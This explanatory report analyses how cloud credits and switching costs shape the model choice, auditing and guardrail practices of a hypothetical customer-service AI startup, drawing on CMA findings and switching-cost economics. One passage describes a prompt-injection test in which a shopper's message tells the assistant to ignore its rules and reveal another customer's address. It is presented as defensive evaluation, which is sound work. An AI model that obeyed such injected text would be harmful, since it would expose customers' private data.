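# How cloud switching costs shape which safety practices downstream AI developers can adopt

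## What a startup rents from a cloud and which safety practices depend on it

A cloud switching cost is the fees, engineers' time, delay and risk of something breaking that a business faces when it moves its computing from one cloud company to another. Competition regulators study these costs because they make it harder for customers to seek a better deal. Switching costs may also affect the safety of AI products. Many companies that sell these products rent both the AI model and the computers that run it, often through one cloud company that may have attracted them with free credits. If switching is hard enough, the cloud company and the model's maker could end up making safety decisions that the seller would otherwise make for itself.

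Fernhill, a company invented for this example, has nine employees and sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. When a shopper asks on a shop's website whether she can return a blender after opening the box, Fernhill's software answers. The assistant could cause harm by promising a refund the shop does not owe, revealing another customer's address, or assuring someone that a recalled heater is safe to use.

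Fernhill wrote the software but did not train the language model that composes the answers. A firm of its size could not afford to. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites a report that OpenAI used a system of 25,000 graphics chips to train its GPT models. These are foundation models, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as models trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This report calls any company that builds a product on someone else's foundation model a downstream developer. The paper uses the term only for companies that modify the model, but Fernhill has safety decisions to make as soon as it starts using an unmodified one. An upstream provider is either the company that trains the model or the cloud that serves it. The two have different powers, so it often matters which one we mean.

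### The three layers

The bottom layer is computing and storage. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) describes cloud services as shared computing resources that customers use on demand without owning the hardware, along with ready-made services for building and running applications. Fernhill rents both kinds, with virtual machines for its program and a database for orders, returns policies and old conversations. It has a good deal of control at this layer. In the definition given by *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, from the US standards agency NIST, the customer controls the operating systems, the storage and its own applications, while the cloud company controls the machinery underneath.

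The largest sellers of this layer are the hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. ISPreview (2025) reported that the vast majority of cloud customers in the UK market use hyperscalers in some form. According to the CMA, Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for raw computing infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent.

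A model platform is a cloud service, built on top of the computing, that offers many models through one account. Amazon's platform, Bedrock, offers more than 100 models, according to AWS's *Overview* of it, from makers including Amazon itself, Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's platform is Foundry. The platform checks who is calling, measures use for the bill and offers tools such as content filters. One cloud company told the CMA that it takes the customer's payment, deducts the cost of the computing and of its own service, and passes the rest to the model's maker. On those terms, both the cloud company and the model's maker earn money from each blender question.

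The model is the top layer. Each time a shopper asks something, it runs on specialised accelerator chips, a process called inference. The CMA distinguishes two ways to access a model. Fernhill can send text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and get text back, or it can obtain a licence to run the model on its own systems, in which case it need not share data with the maker. Anyone can take the second route if the model is open-weight, meaning that its trained parameters can be downloaded. A cloud can still supply the machines. Microsoft, for example, offers to place a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines, which gives the startup control but also makes it responsible for upkeep.

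The affiliated models on a hyperscaler's platform are its own and those of companies it has invested in or formed a partnership with. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three such partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic) and in January 2025 put the total investment at more than $20 billion. In what the CMA calls a compute partnership, the model's maker gets cheaper or preferential computing, and the cloud gets preferential or exclusive access to the maker's models. These partnerships need not be exclusive. Anthropic's hyperscaler partners include Amazon and Google, and the CMA listed the French company Mistral as a partner of all three hyperscalers. A cloud has a reason to promote its affiliated models, but its rivals may well sell them too.

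### The path of one question

The shopper's question about the blender first goes to Fernhill's own program, which runs on a rented machine. The program looks up her order and the shop's returns policy, then combines them with her question and standing instructions, such as never to promise a refund without an order number. The combined text is the prompt. Up to this point, Fernhill has decided how each step works and can record all of it.

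The program sends the prompt to the model platform. Microsoft says that Foundry checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time and filters them using configured thresholds. This kind of filter is a guardrail, a check outside the model that inspects what goes in or comes out. The model, whose general behaviour its maker set during training, then writes an answer. Over an API, Fernhill can see the text that enters and leaves the model, but not the computation in between. The answer returns to Fernhill's program, which has a last chance to check it before the shopper reads it.

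Upstream providers may keep a copy of the exchange because they check for abuse of their services. The rules vary by combination of cloud and model, and are in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft's privacy documentation and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and Claude Fable is one of its most capable lines.

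| Model and platform | What the upstream provider may keep | Who may examine it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS, but not Anthropic | AWS |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Samples of exchanges that show signs of abuse | Microsoft, but not OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Claude models in Microsoft Foundry | Content including whatever Anthropic's safety systems flag | Anthropic | Anthropic |
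| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Google Cloud |

The third row is unusual because Fernhill would pay for Claude through its Azure bill, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic runs it on either Azure's machines or its own, and offers the Fable models only on its own machines. A startup could reasonably believe that it had rented everything from Microsoft when Anthropic was handling every prompt.

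Fernhill does control how AWS retains its data, but the strictest setting rules out some models. AWS's *Data retention* describes modes ranging from storing nothing to letting AWS staff review stored data, and each model requires a minimum mode. If Fernhill chooses zero retention, Bedrock rejects its requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 unless it has an approved exception, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access.

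The conditions can also change after a product is finished. When Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, AWS's launch instructions (2026) told customers to turn on a mode that let Amazon share their prompts with Anthropic, the model's maker. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that there was no alternative mode, and that data sent to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. By October, AWS had reclassified that mode as a legacy setting and was doing the reviewing itself, sharing nothing with Anthropic. Fernhill would have had to change what it told its client shops about data sharing between June and October, even if its own code had stayed the same.

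The customer's size also matters a little. Under its standard online terms, Google may log prompts to most of its own models if its classifiers flag them as suspicious, and its staff may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. A nine-person company that signed up on a website would normally be on the standard terms.

### Choosing, auditing and changing a model

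A safety practice is anything a developer does to reduce harm. Three kinds matter for Fernhill: choosing a model for its safety properties, auditing the model it has, and changing how that model behaves. A safety property here is a measurable feature of the model or its service that affects harm, such as how often the model misleads people or what it refuses to do.

Fernhill could write two hundred awkward shopper questions, test several models on them and choose the one that least often invents a returns policy. It could also hide a command in a shopper's message, telling the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal the previous customer's address, and reject any model that complies. Both tests are cheap, but they help only if Fernhill can get more than one suitable model on terms and at a price it can accept, and can afford to rebuild around the one it chooses.

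Auditing examines the model already in the product. Fernhill might pay an outside tester to spend a week trying to persuade the assistant to give improper refunds. It might also rerun its two hundred questions each time the model's maker releases a new version, and compare the answers with the old ones. Both audits require only prompts and answers, so Fernhill needs no permission beyond the ordinary terms of service. But an auditor who wants to know why the model failed, or what its maker tested before release, needs documents or access that only an upstream provider can grant.

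To change the assistant's behaviour, Fernhill could add a guardrail that holds back any answer promising more than £50 until an employee approves it. The rule will work with any model on any cloud if Fernhill writes it into its own program, but Fernhill will have to rebuild it after a move if it uses the platform's tools. Fernhill could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on Fernhill's own examples, perhaps a few hundred conversations in which the assistant hands an upset shopper over to a person. For that it needs either the weights or a platform that offers fine-tuning for that model, and the platform may keep some control over the result. In Foundry, Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on fine-tuned models and classes each as deployable or not deployable.

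Giving downstream developers more power to change a model does not always make it safer. Williams and colleagues point out that if a model's maker has trained it to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, a downstream developer could potentially override that training. An upstream restriction may therefore block a useful correction or a dangerous change.

### The chain from credits to safety

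The suspicion about cloud dependence takes the form of a causal chain:

credits → dependence on a cloud → dependence on a model → fewer safety practices

A hyperscaler would give Fernhill cloud credits, a free allowance it could spend only on that cloud. Fernhill would build on that cloud's database and tools, and by the time the credits ran out, moving would cost more than it would gain. It would take its model from the same cloud's platform, because the account was already open and the credits covered the bill, and fit its product to that model. After a year or so, it would have stopped comparing alternatives. It would audit as far as the upstream providers allowed and correct the assistant with whatever tools they supplied.

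Each link in the chain could fail even if the others hold. Fernhill might spend its credits and then leave the cloud. It might stay with the cloud but change models every few months. It might depend wholly on one model and still test it every week, since the tests described above work even if Fernhill cannot replace the model. Good evidence that credits tie startups to clouds would therefore show very little about safety without evidence for the later links.

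The middle arrow joins two costs that people easily confuse. The cloud switching cost is the cost of moving the product to another cloud, while the model switching cost is the cost of replacing the model inside the product, wherever the product runs. A startup can face a high cost of one kind and a low cost of the other.

If Fernhill cannot afford to leave Azure, it can still call many models over the internet, because makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access through their own APIs, which accept requests from programs running in any cloud. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI's API is a separate service, and the models in Foundry do not interact with it. The change to Fernhill's program may be small. The sample code in a mid-2026 version of AWS's *Overview* reaches models on Bedrock with the same software libraries that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own services.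 But Fernhill would take on another contract, another bill that its cloud credits may not cover, and another company that handles its shoppers' messages.

If Fernhill were on Bedrock, with more than 100 models in the same account, replacing its model could still take weeks. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team that works with one family of models gradually learns its strengths, its typical failures and the best ways to adapt it. Where that knowledge does not carry over, a new model means recalibrating the product, which the paper calls a form of learning-based lock-in. Fernhill's instructions, its guardrail settings and its sense of which answers need a second look would all come from experience with the old model. It would have to recalibrate them even if it never left its cloud and had paid full price from the first day.

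## How switching costs work, from the opening discount to the locked-in customer

Recalibrating the assistant for a new model is a typical switching cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey for the *Handbook of Industrial Organization*, traces such costs to an investment that a buyer made for one seller and must repeat for the next. The investment may be in equipment, in a relationship or in learning how a product behaves.

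Some of these costs recur if the buyer switches back, and others don't. Once Fernhill's engineers have learned two clouds' databases, they can return to the first without learning it again. But if they have to copy several years of stored conversations between the clouds, Fernhill pays for the copying on every move. Contractual costs, such as a loyalty discount that a customer forfeits by leaving, hurt the customer without using up anyone's labour. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, observed that any of these costs can make identical products different for a customer who has already bought one of them. Two clouds might suit Fernhill equally well on its first day, but one might suit it much better a year later even if neither has changed.

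### Why sellers discount early and charge more later

The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey has two sellers, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs either seller c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching sellers costs the customer s. In the first period, neither seller can commit to a price for the second.

In the second period, the rival will not price below its own cost, c₂, so the current seller can charge just under c₂ + s, where s is the cost of switching, and keep the customer. Both sellers foresee in the first period that whoever wins the customer will earn an extra s later, so they bid the opening price down to c₁ − s, where c₁ is the first-period cost of serving the customer. If it costs $100 to serve the customer in each period and $30 to switch, the customer pays $70 in the first period and $130 in the second.

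The total is $200, the same as the customer would have paid with no switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer therefore warn against concluding from lock-in alone that a market has a competition problem. In this model the opening price is below cost without being predatory, and the later price is above cost even though the sellers competed away all their profit. The customer does not need to anticipate the later price, because sellers competing for that later profit already lower the opening price to match.

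This result no longer holds under small changes to the model. If the customer can choose how much to buy, it will buy too much at the low price and too little at the high one. Fernhill might run its two hundred test questions every night while its computing is free, then once a month when it has to pay a marked-up price. Sellers may also spend their expected later profits on advertising instead of discounts, so customers pay the high price without first getting the low one.

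Customers who do think ahead can end up paying more as a result. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) models two sellers of somewhat different products whose customers are partly locked in by the second period. These customers understand that a seller with a larger market share will charge more later, so an early price cut attracts fewer of them than it otherwise would. The early price is still lower than the later one, but both may be higher than without switching costs.

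Over many periods, each seller has old customers to profit from and new ones to attract. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, describes the choice as one between a high price that harvests profit from locked-in customers and a low price that captures market share. Farrell and Klemperer write the value of a firm as

V(now) = profit(now) + δ × V(next period, given the customers it has now)

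where δ, a number below one, is the weight the firm gives to the future. A price cut reduces the first term and increases the second. Discounts should be deepest in young, fast-growing markets, where few customers are attached to anyone and future sales will be large. Generous credits for AI startups fit that prediction, although a cloud might also offer them for other reasons. Firms that need cash quickly should do the opposite. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by Chevalier and Scharfstein which found that, during recessions, the American supermarket chains under the most financial strain raised their prices relative to other chains.

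A seller that must charge everyone the same price cannot charge existing customers more while offering new ones a discount. In the model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the firm with attached customers typically serves them and leaves new buyers to its rival, so switching costs can encourage new firms to enter. Farrell and Klemperer add that entry is much harder for a firm that needs to be large from the start, because it must win customers who are already attached to another seller. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models an endless series of periods in which new customers arrive and some old ones leave, and finds that prices and profits are both higher than they would be without switching costs.

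### When switching costs lower prices

This was the standard view for some years. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) challenged it with a model fitted to data on packaged groceries, whose buyers tend to stick with a brand out of habit. In the simulations, prices were up to 18 percent lower with switching costs than without them. Prices fell at first as switching costs increased, and rose again only once those costs were large.

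Moderate switching costs make customers worth winning without making them very profitable to exploit. A shopper with a mild attachment to one margarine will leave if its price rises much, so its maker can earn little extra from her. A rival must offer her something extra to overcome the habit, but it can expect her to stay for a while once she switches. When everyone pays the same shelf price, existing customers also get the discount meant for new ones.

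Later theorists have tried to establish which effect is stronger in which market. Cabral (2012) concluded that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive ones less so. A competitive market here is one with two sellers of about equal size, or with sellers who care a great deal about the future. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, found that the harm from switching costs comes in the short run and when one firm is much larger than the other. Andrew Rhodes likewise found that switching costs tend to lower prices in the long run but are more likely to raise them in the short run.

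Evidence from one market favours the older view. American businesses used to lose their freephone 800 number if they changed telephone company, until a reform let them keep it. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response. The cuts were larger on larger contracts, whose holders had probably been more firmly locked in. Prices fell even though the market was growing rapidly, which in theory gives sellers a strong reason to keep prices low to win new customers.

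The grocery model doesn't fit cloud companies well, because they can charge customers different prices. A credit goes only to customers who qualify, so a cloud company can offer a startup free computing without reducing the bill of a company that joined five years ago. Existing cloud customers therefore lose much of the protection that margarine buyers have when a seller must lower its price for everyone to attract new buyers. This makes a discount followed by a higher price more likely.

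Economists have written little about the cloud industry. *The Economics of the Cloud*, a 2024 survey by Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani, called the literature "meagre". *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (2026), by the same three economists and Alexandre de Cornière, presents a formal model in which two cloud companies sit at the ends of a line and users are spread along it. The closer a user is to a cloud, the better that cloud suits it. Between the first and second periods, every user moves to a new random position because needs change. In one of the paper's examples, an AI startup begins on AWS for its flexible pricing and later wants the specialised chips of another cloud.

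Each cloud sets its opening price at the start, together with an egress fee, which is a charge for moving data out. It sets its second price only after the users have chosen. A user that leaves pays the fee as well as its own cost of moving, s, while the cloud it leaves pays k to transfer the data. In equilibrium the two prices are

first price = c + τ − (2δ/9)(τ − k − s)

second price = c + τ + (1/3)(τ − k − s)

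where c is the cost of serving a user and τ measures how much users care about fit. With no fees and no costs of moving, the price would be c + τ in both periods. If we put in values that the paper uses for one of its illustrations (τ = 1, c = 0.1, k = 0.2, s = 0.05 and δ = 0.3), that benchmark is 1.10, the first price is 1.05 and the second is 1.35. The egress fee comes to 0.70, more than three times what the transfer costs the cloud.

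The most important result for safety is how many users move. With these values, one user in eight changes cloud in the second period, but three in eight would if each moved whenever the improvement in fit exceeded the true cost of moving. The formulas imply that the first share is one third of the second whatever the values. The other two thirds of the larger group stay with a cloud that no longer suits them best. In the model, fit covers anything about a cloud that some users prefer and others do not, which could include some safety features.

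Capping the egress fee always helps users in this model, but it can give cloud providers a reason to make moving harder in other ways, such as by deepening users' reliance on proprietary tools. If providers can sign long-term contracts that fix prices for both periods, a cap has no effect.

The model leaves out new clouds entering the market, size differences between existing ones, and startup credits. It also gives a large role to egress fees, which may be minor in practice. Toulouse School of Economics' *Into the cloud* puts them at a very small share of users' total costs. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate these fees, supported the research with a grant.

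### A $150,000 credit, worked through

Suppose Cloud A gives Fernhill a $150,000 credit. Fernhill uses $10,000 of computing a month, so the credit lasts 15 months. By then, moving to Cloud B would carry a one-time cost of $60,000, mostly in engineers' time. Fernhill plans for the 24 months after the credit runs out. These figures are invented, and the calculations ignore discounting, so a dollar in two years counts as much as a dollar today.

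If B charges $10,000 a month, A can charge up to $12,500 before Fernhill would save money by moving, because the extra $2,500 a month adds up over 24 months to $60,000, the cost of leaving. Fernhill is still better off for having taken the credit. It pays A nothing for 15 months and then at most $300,000 over the next 24, while B would have charged it $390,000 over the whole 39 months. A may also come out ahead. If $10,000 worth of computing costs A $5,000 to supply, the credit costs it $75,000, and at the higher price it earns $180,000 after supply costs over the following two years.

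The limit of $2,500 assumes that A fixes one price for the 24 months. If A could raise its price after a year, Fernhill would have only 12 months left to recover the $60,000, and A could charge an extra $5,000 a month. Competition restrains such increases. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos studied an established seller that faces a new rival in every later period. They proved that if all customers have the same switching cost, the seller earns no more over the whole future than it would in a single period. A rival that won the customer would gain the same hold over it, so the rival is willing to offer a discount up front. With enough such rivals, A could collect about $60,000 from Fernhill in total, rather than $60,000 every two years.

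Now suppose that A and B charge the same, but B is safer, perhaps because its filter catches more of the assistant's false promises of refunds. The added safety is worth v dollars a month to Fernhill, counting the refunds it avoids and the client shops it keeps. Fernhill moves only if 24 × v is more than $60,000, so v must exceed $2,500. If v is $2,000, Fernhill is right to give up $48,000 worth of safety over the two years, because getting it would cost $60,000.

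B might also offer its own credit. A $100,000 credit would more than cover the cost of the move, and Fernhill would use it up in ten months. The table compares several offers from B.

| B's offer, compared with A's | Worth to Fernhill over 24 months | Does a $60,000 move pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Price lower by $2,000 a month | $48,000 | No |
| Same price, safety gain worth $2,000 a month | $48,000 | No |
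| Price lower by $1,500 and safety gain worth $1,500 a month | $72,000 | Yes |
| Same price and safety, $100,000 credit | $100,000 | Yes |
| Same price, safety loss worth $1,500 a month, $100,000 credit | $64,000 | Yes |

The third row shows that A has a single allowance of $2,500 a month, which it can use up by charging more or by offering weaker safety. If it already overcharges Fernhill by $1,500, only $1,000 is left for weaker safety. It therefore takes a smaller safety advantage to draw a customer away from an overpriced cloud than from a cheap one.

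In the last row, B's credit exceeds the cost of moving by $40,000, so B could be worse than A on safety by almost $1,667 a month and still win the customer. Credits from rivals undo the lock-in, but they do not direct startups towards safer suppliers.

Telephone companies, credit card companies and other subscription businesses have long made offers like B's, paying customers to leave a rival. Taylor (2003), in *Supplier surfing*, found that with three or more firms, competition pushes the price for switchers below cost while customers who stay pay a premium. Each firm then profits from its existing customers and expects to make nothing on a new one. With three hyperscalers, this would favour startups willing to keep moving, although each move takes engineers' time away from the product.

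### From prices to safety

The calculation about v describes a real startup only if the startup values safety, can observe it, and has suppliers that differ in it. We can assume all three conditions hold for prices, since every buyer prefers a lower bill and can read it, and two clouds can easily charge different amounts.

Fernhill cares about safety mainly because of its own costs. Suppose that B's safer service would prevent $8,000 worth of harm a month, mostly to shoppers who would otherwise have trusted a wrong answer about a recalled heater, and that only $1,000 of this harm would cost Fernhill anything, through complaints and lost contracts. The total benefit is well above the $2,500 needed to justify switching, but Fernhill stays with A because its own share is below that amount. If switching were free, the $1,000 would be enough to make Fernhill move, but free switching would not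 solve the problem if Fernhill's share were zero.

Safety is harder to observe than price. Farrell and Klemperer assume that buyers know the quality of every product before they buy any of them. They note that when people must use a product to learn its quality, they prefer to stay with a brand they have tried and liked, which looks much like a switching cost even if moving is free. If Fernhill thinks B's safety gain is equally likely to be worth $4,000 a month or nothing, the average gain of $2,000 a month is too small to justify moving, so Fernhill stays. If a test could settle the question first, Fernhill would move only after a good result and would end up $36,000 ahead after paying for the move. Because the chance of a good result is one in two, the test is worth up to $18,000. Running two hundred questions through B's service costs far less than that but may not reveal a rare and expensive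 failure.

If buyers cannot observe safety, a seller may also reduce it once they are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer point out that "consumers can equally be exploited with low qualities" instead of high prices, and that a contract fixing the price does little to help when quality is hard to specify in writing. They cite an argument by Farrell and Shapiro that such a contract may even leave a customer who expects exploitation anyway worse off than no contract, because a seller that cannot raise the price will take its profit in a more wasteful way. A promise never to raise Fernhill's bill would not stop A from spending less on its filters.

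A can charge an old customer more than a new one, but it cannot easily give the old customer a less safe answer if both call the same model through the same filter. Safety is then like margarine's shelf price, which is the same for every shopper, so new customers who compare clouds carefully would protect the locked-in ones as well. That protection is weaker for services that a cloud provides to each customer separately, such as help after an incident.

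Suppliers must also differ, and the difference must come from the cloud itself. A startup that moves from one hyperscaler to another but keeps the same Claude model might gain a better filter or stricter data handling, but not a safer model. If B's advantage is a model that Fernhill can also call from A, Fernhill avoids the $60,000 and pays only to switch models. If switching models cost $6,000, any safety gain worth more than $250 a month would justify it.

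## What cloud credits do and what it costs to leave a cloud

The $150,000 credit in Fernhill's example is the maximum Microsoft offers under its current standard programme. In practice, a startup rarely gets the maximum at the start and may not be able to spend its credits on the model it wants. According to the CMA's provisional report on the cloud market, the customer usually knows the amount in advance and redeems the credit against its bill. If the credit has a time limit, the customer loses whatever it has not spent by then.

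### Who gets credits, and how much

AWS reserves its largest standard credit award for startups that come through an investor or a similar backer. According to an AWS guide (2026), a startup can get up to $200,000 if it belongs to one of the thousands of investment firms, accelerators and other organisations in AWS's network and has not yet raised a Series B round. A self-funded startup gets $1,000 and may reach $5,000. The credits usually expire within one to two years. AWS reports that it has given out more than $8 billion in credits since 2013 and that more than 350,000 startups have joined the programme. The average is about $23,000 per member, roughly a ninth of the current maximum.

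Google offers more to AI companies, on narrower terms. Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups* advertises $350,000 in credits over two years to startups with recent venture funding whose main product uses, or will use, Gemini, Google's family of models. In the first year, credits cover the whole bill up to $250,000. In the second, they cover only 20 percent of it, up to a further $100,000, so a startup has to use $500,000 worth of services that year to receive the full $100,000. If Fernhill qualified and used $10,000 of computing a month, it would receive $120,000 in the first year and $24,000 in the second, for a total of $144,000, well under half the advertised figure.

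Microsoft raises a startup's credit as the startup uses more of Azure. The limit is $1,000 on joining and $5,000 once Microsoft has verified the business. It rises to $25,000 for a startup that uses at least five Azure services for about 60 days, and to $50,000 for one that uses seven. The full $150,000 requires ten services and about $3,000 of usage a month. Startups with a referral from an investor in Microsoft's network can skip much of this. InnMind's *Microsoft for Startups*, a listing on a site that collects offers for founders, puts their usual starting credit at $100,000.

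The Microsoft scheme ties the size of the award to the number of services a startup would have to replace if it left. Suppose each service would cost Fernhill $6,000 to replace. Going from five services to ten raises its credit by $125,000 and its cost of leaving by $30,000, so Fernhill still comes out well ahead. But spread over the 24 months after the credit runs out, that $30,000 means Microsoft could be another $1,250 a month worse than a rival before Fernhill would gain by moving.

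However, the number of services is only a rough guide to dependence. Plain virtual machines count towards the total even though they are among the easier things to move. InnMind also reports that a service counts if the startup keeps spending at least $1 on it, so a founder could reach ten services even if the product hardly uses several of them.

In October 2024, the CMA listed AWS's standard credit maximum at $100,000, with up to $300,000 more for AI work. The standard maximum has since doubled, while Microsoft's and Google's maximums have not changed. Startups cannot count on any of these terms lasting. TechRadar's *Microsoft pulls program that gave a generous Azure boost to AI startups* reported that Microsoft, before its present scheme, abruptly cut the maximum to $5,000 for startups without investor backing. Some of those startups may already have budgeted for $150,000.

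### Which models the credits pay for

The three hyperscalers have different rules for spending credits on other companies' models. Under terms AWS updated in January 2026, startups may use credits for these models on Bedrock. AWS credits do not otherwise cover purchases from AWS Marketplace, its store for other companies' products.

Microsoft's credits cover models that Azure sells directly, including OpenAI's, but not models whose makers bill separately. Google's rule is the strictest. Google Cloud's *Google for Startups Cloud Program* advertises a choice of more than 200 models, including Claude, but bars startups from spending their credits on any third-party model. According to Google Cloud's *Startup Perks*, some members who ask their account executive may receive a separate $10,000 for models from partners such as Anthropic and Mistral.

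| Model | AWS credits | Microsoft credits | Google Cloud credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Yes | No | Only the separate $10,000 |
| Mistral's models | Yes | Some | Only the separate $10,000 |

Microsoft's list has grown recently. MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry* reported in August 2026 that startups could spend eligible Azure credits on 26 open-weight models, from makers including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Fireworks, which specialises in running models for others, does the computing. Startups can also spend credits on ordinary virtual machines and run open-weight models there themselves, which should work on all three clouds.

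Founders do not always notice that their credits exclude some models. In *Azure AI Foundry presents third-party AI models as native Azure services*, one founder, Sevriukov (2026), described an unexpected invoice for €999.60 after using Claude through Microsoft's platform. According to the post, the platform displayed Microsoft's models and other companies' models in the same way, with no warning that credits did not cover some of them. Microsoft's documentation does tell startups to check before they deploy a third-party model, but a founder might still test two models side by side, believing both were free.

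### Whether credits trap startups

Civo, a small British cloud company that competes for the same startups, called credits "the Trojan Horse to vendor lock-in" in its response to the CMA's provisional decision. It said that customers who left for a larger cloud's credits always promised to return once they had spent them, and never did. Civo also told the CMA that one large cloud company had offered a small rival's customer three years of free computing to move, and that another had offered $500,000.

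Civo has a commercial interest in limits on credits. Its customers did not come back, possibly because they found the new cloud too expensive to leave or because they preferred its wider range of services. Their departure from Civo also shows that a large enough credit can pay for a move.

Trade groups with ties to Google took opposing positions on cloud credits before the CMA. The Startup Coalition, which Google supports, said startups would have major concerns about any attempt to limit free credits. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google Cloud, considered the largest providers' credits anti-competitive.

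Jigsaw, a research firm, interviewed cloud customers for the CMA. Its 2024 report found that startups often used several clouds in their early years to collect credits from each. Some ran services on a cloud they planned to leave as soon as the credits ended. One startup had been with IBM for six months when Google offered it $300,000 in credits over two years if it moved everything across, and it accepted. These startups behaved like the customers in Taylor's model of subscription markets, who keep switching to get new-customer discounts.

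The IBM case is weaker evidence against lock-in than it appears. A startup can't build much in six months, so this one had little to move. Google also required it to bring all its computing to one cloud, which would have made the next move harder. Planning to leave when the credits run out is also easy in the first year, before the product depends on the cloud's database.

Civo described its own lost customers, while Jigsaw recorded what a limited number of founders had done or meant to do. Neither counted how many startups leave when their credits expire. A good test would follow startups for a year or two after their credits expire and compare them with similar startups that paid from the beginning. If credits create lock-in, the startups that received them should be less likely to leave when another cloud makes a better offer.

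Credits look small compared with the other discounts that cloud companies give. The CMA based this comparison on the *Cloud services market study final report* by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that had referred the market to it. The report found that committed spend discounts, which customers get for promising to spend a set sum, were worth 10 to 15 times as much as credits. Discounts for committing to a particular service, such as virtual machines, for a fixed period were worth about four times as much as credits.

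These ratios are more useful for judging the whole market than one startup. A credit that pays Fernhill's entire bill for 15 months is a 100 percent discount for Fernhill, even if it is a small item in the cloud company's accounts.

The provisional report concluded that credits had too little effect to keep small cloud companies out of the market or stop them growing. In its final decision of July 2025, the CMA found that credits were not currently harming competition, but could do so later if their value grew or their scope changed. Neither finding settles whether credits make a startup dependent on its cloud, because several clouds could compete hard for Fernhill's business and the one it chose could still be expensive to leave.

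When a startup's credits run out, Microsoft converts the account to pay-as-you-go billing and charges the card on file, so the startup becomes a paying customer without having to decide anything. Microsoft also deducts credits at pay-as-you-go rates, so the startup can estimate its first bill from its usage reports.

The switching-cost theory predicts a high price for locked-in customers, but this is less worrying here because the standard price Fernhill pays after its credits is the same one Azure charges new customers who never had any. Microsoft cannot raise it for former credit holders alone. Lock-in is more likely to cost Fernhill money when it grows large enough to negotiate a discount, because Microsoft will know that leaving would be expensive for Fernhill.

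### What the bill for leaving contains

In the earlier example, moving cost Fernhill $60,000, mostly in engineers' time. Suppose two engineers spend ten weeks on the move at $2,500 a week each, for a total of $50,000. Fernhill also has to pay for both clouds during a month of changeover, which adds $10,000.

Regulators give **egress fees** a lot of attention, but the fees would hardly matter to Fernhill. If it has stored ten million conversations of ten kilobytes each, it has 100 gigabytes to move, which would cost $10 at an assumed fee of ten cents a gigabyte. A startup with 500 terabytes of video would pay $50,000 at the same rate.

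The CMA's final decision described egress fees as a key commercial barrier, particularly for smaller customers and for those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending. The customers in the CMA's *Appendix O* disagreed about how much the fees mattered. One said the fees had never exceeded 0.5 percent of its monthly bill and that the main cost of switching was time and effort. Another, moving from Google to AWS, said the fees affected which data it chose to take. Jigsaw's interviewees generally did not see egress fees as the main barrier and cited technical difficulties more often.

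The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* points out that customers who expect high fees may avoid switching and so never pay them. Small payments therefore do not prove that the fees are harmless. At least one cloud company thought the fees helped to keep customers. The CMA's *Appendix P Egress fees internal documents* describes a discussion inside an unnamed provider about abolishing the fees to become the "no lock-in cloud", which the provider judged too costly and too easy for competitors to copy.

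Some cloud companies have since begun to waive egress fees for customers who switch. The CMA's *Appendix N* attributes these programmes to the EU's Data Act, which includes rules on the fees. The CMA collected customers' views before the programmes began, so the fees may now be less of an obstacle to a complete move.

One of Jigsaw's interviewees put the egress cost of keeping large databases synchronised between two clouds at ten times the cost of switching. Fernhill could avoid most of this cost because it would only need to send prompts to a model on another cloud. Sending a million prompts a month, at ten kilobytes each, would cost it $1 a month at the assumed rate. Egress fees would therefore give a text-based AI startup very little reason to stay with its current cloud.

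**Rebuilding on different interfaces** would take most of the engineers' ten weeks. Fernhill's own program runs on a rented virtual machine and should need few changes. The database is harder to move if only one cloud sells it, because the engineers must convert the stored data and rewrite every request the program sends to it. They must also recreate the rules on who may read which records, the error-logging system, and any guardrail Fernhill built with the platform's tools. Then they run the old and new versions side by side until they trust the new one.

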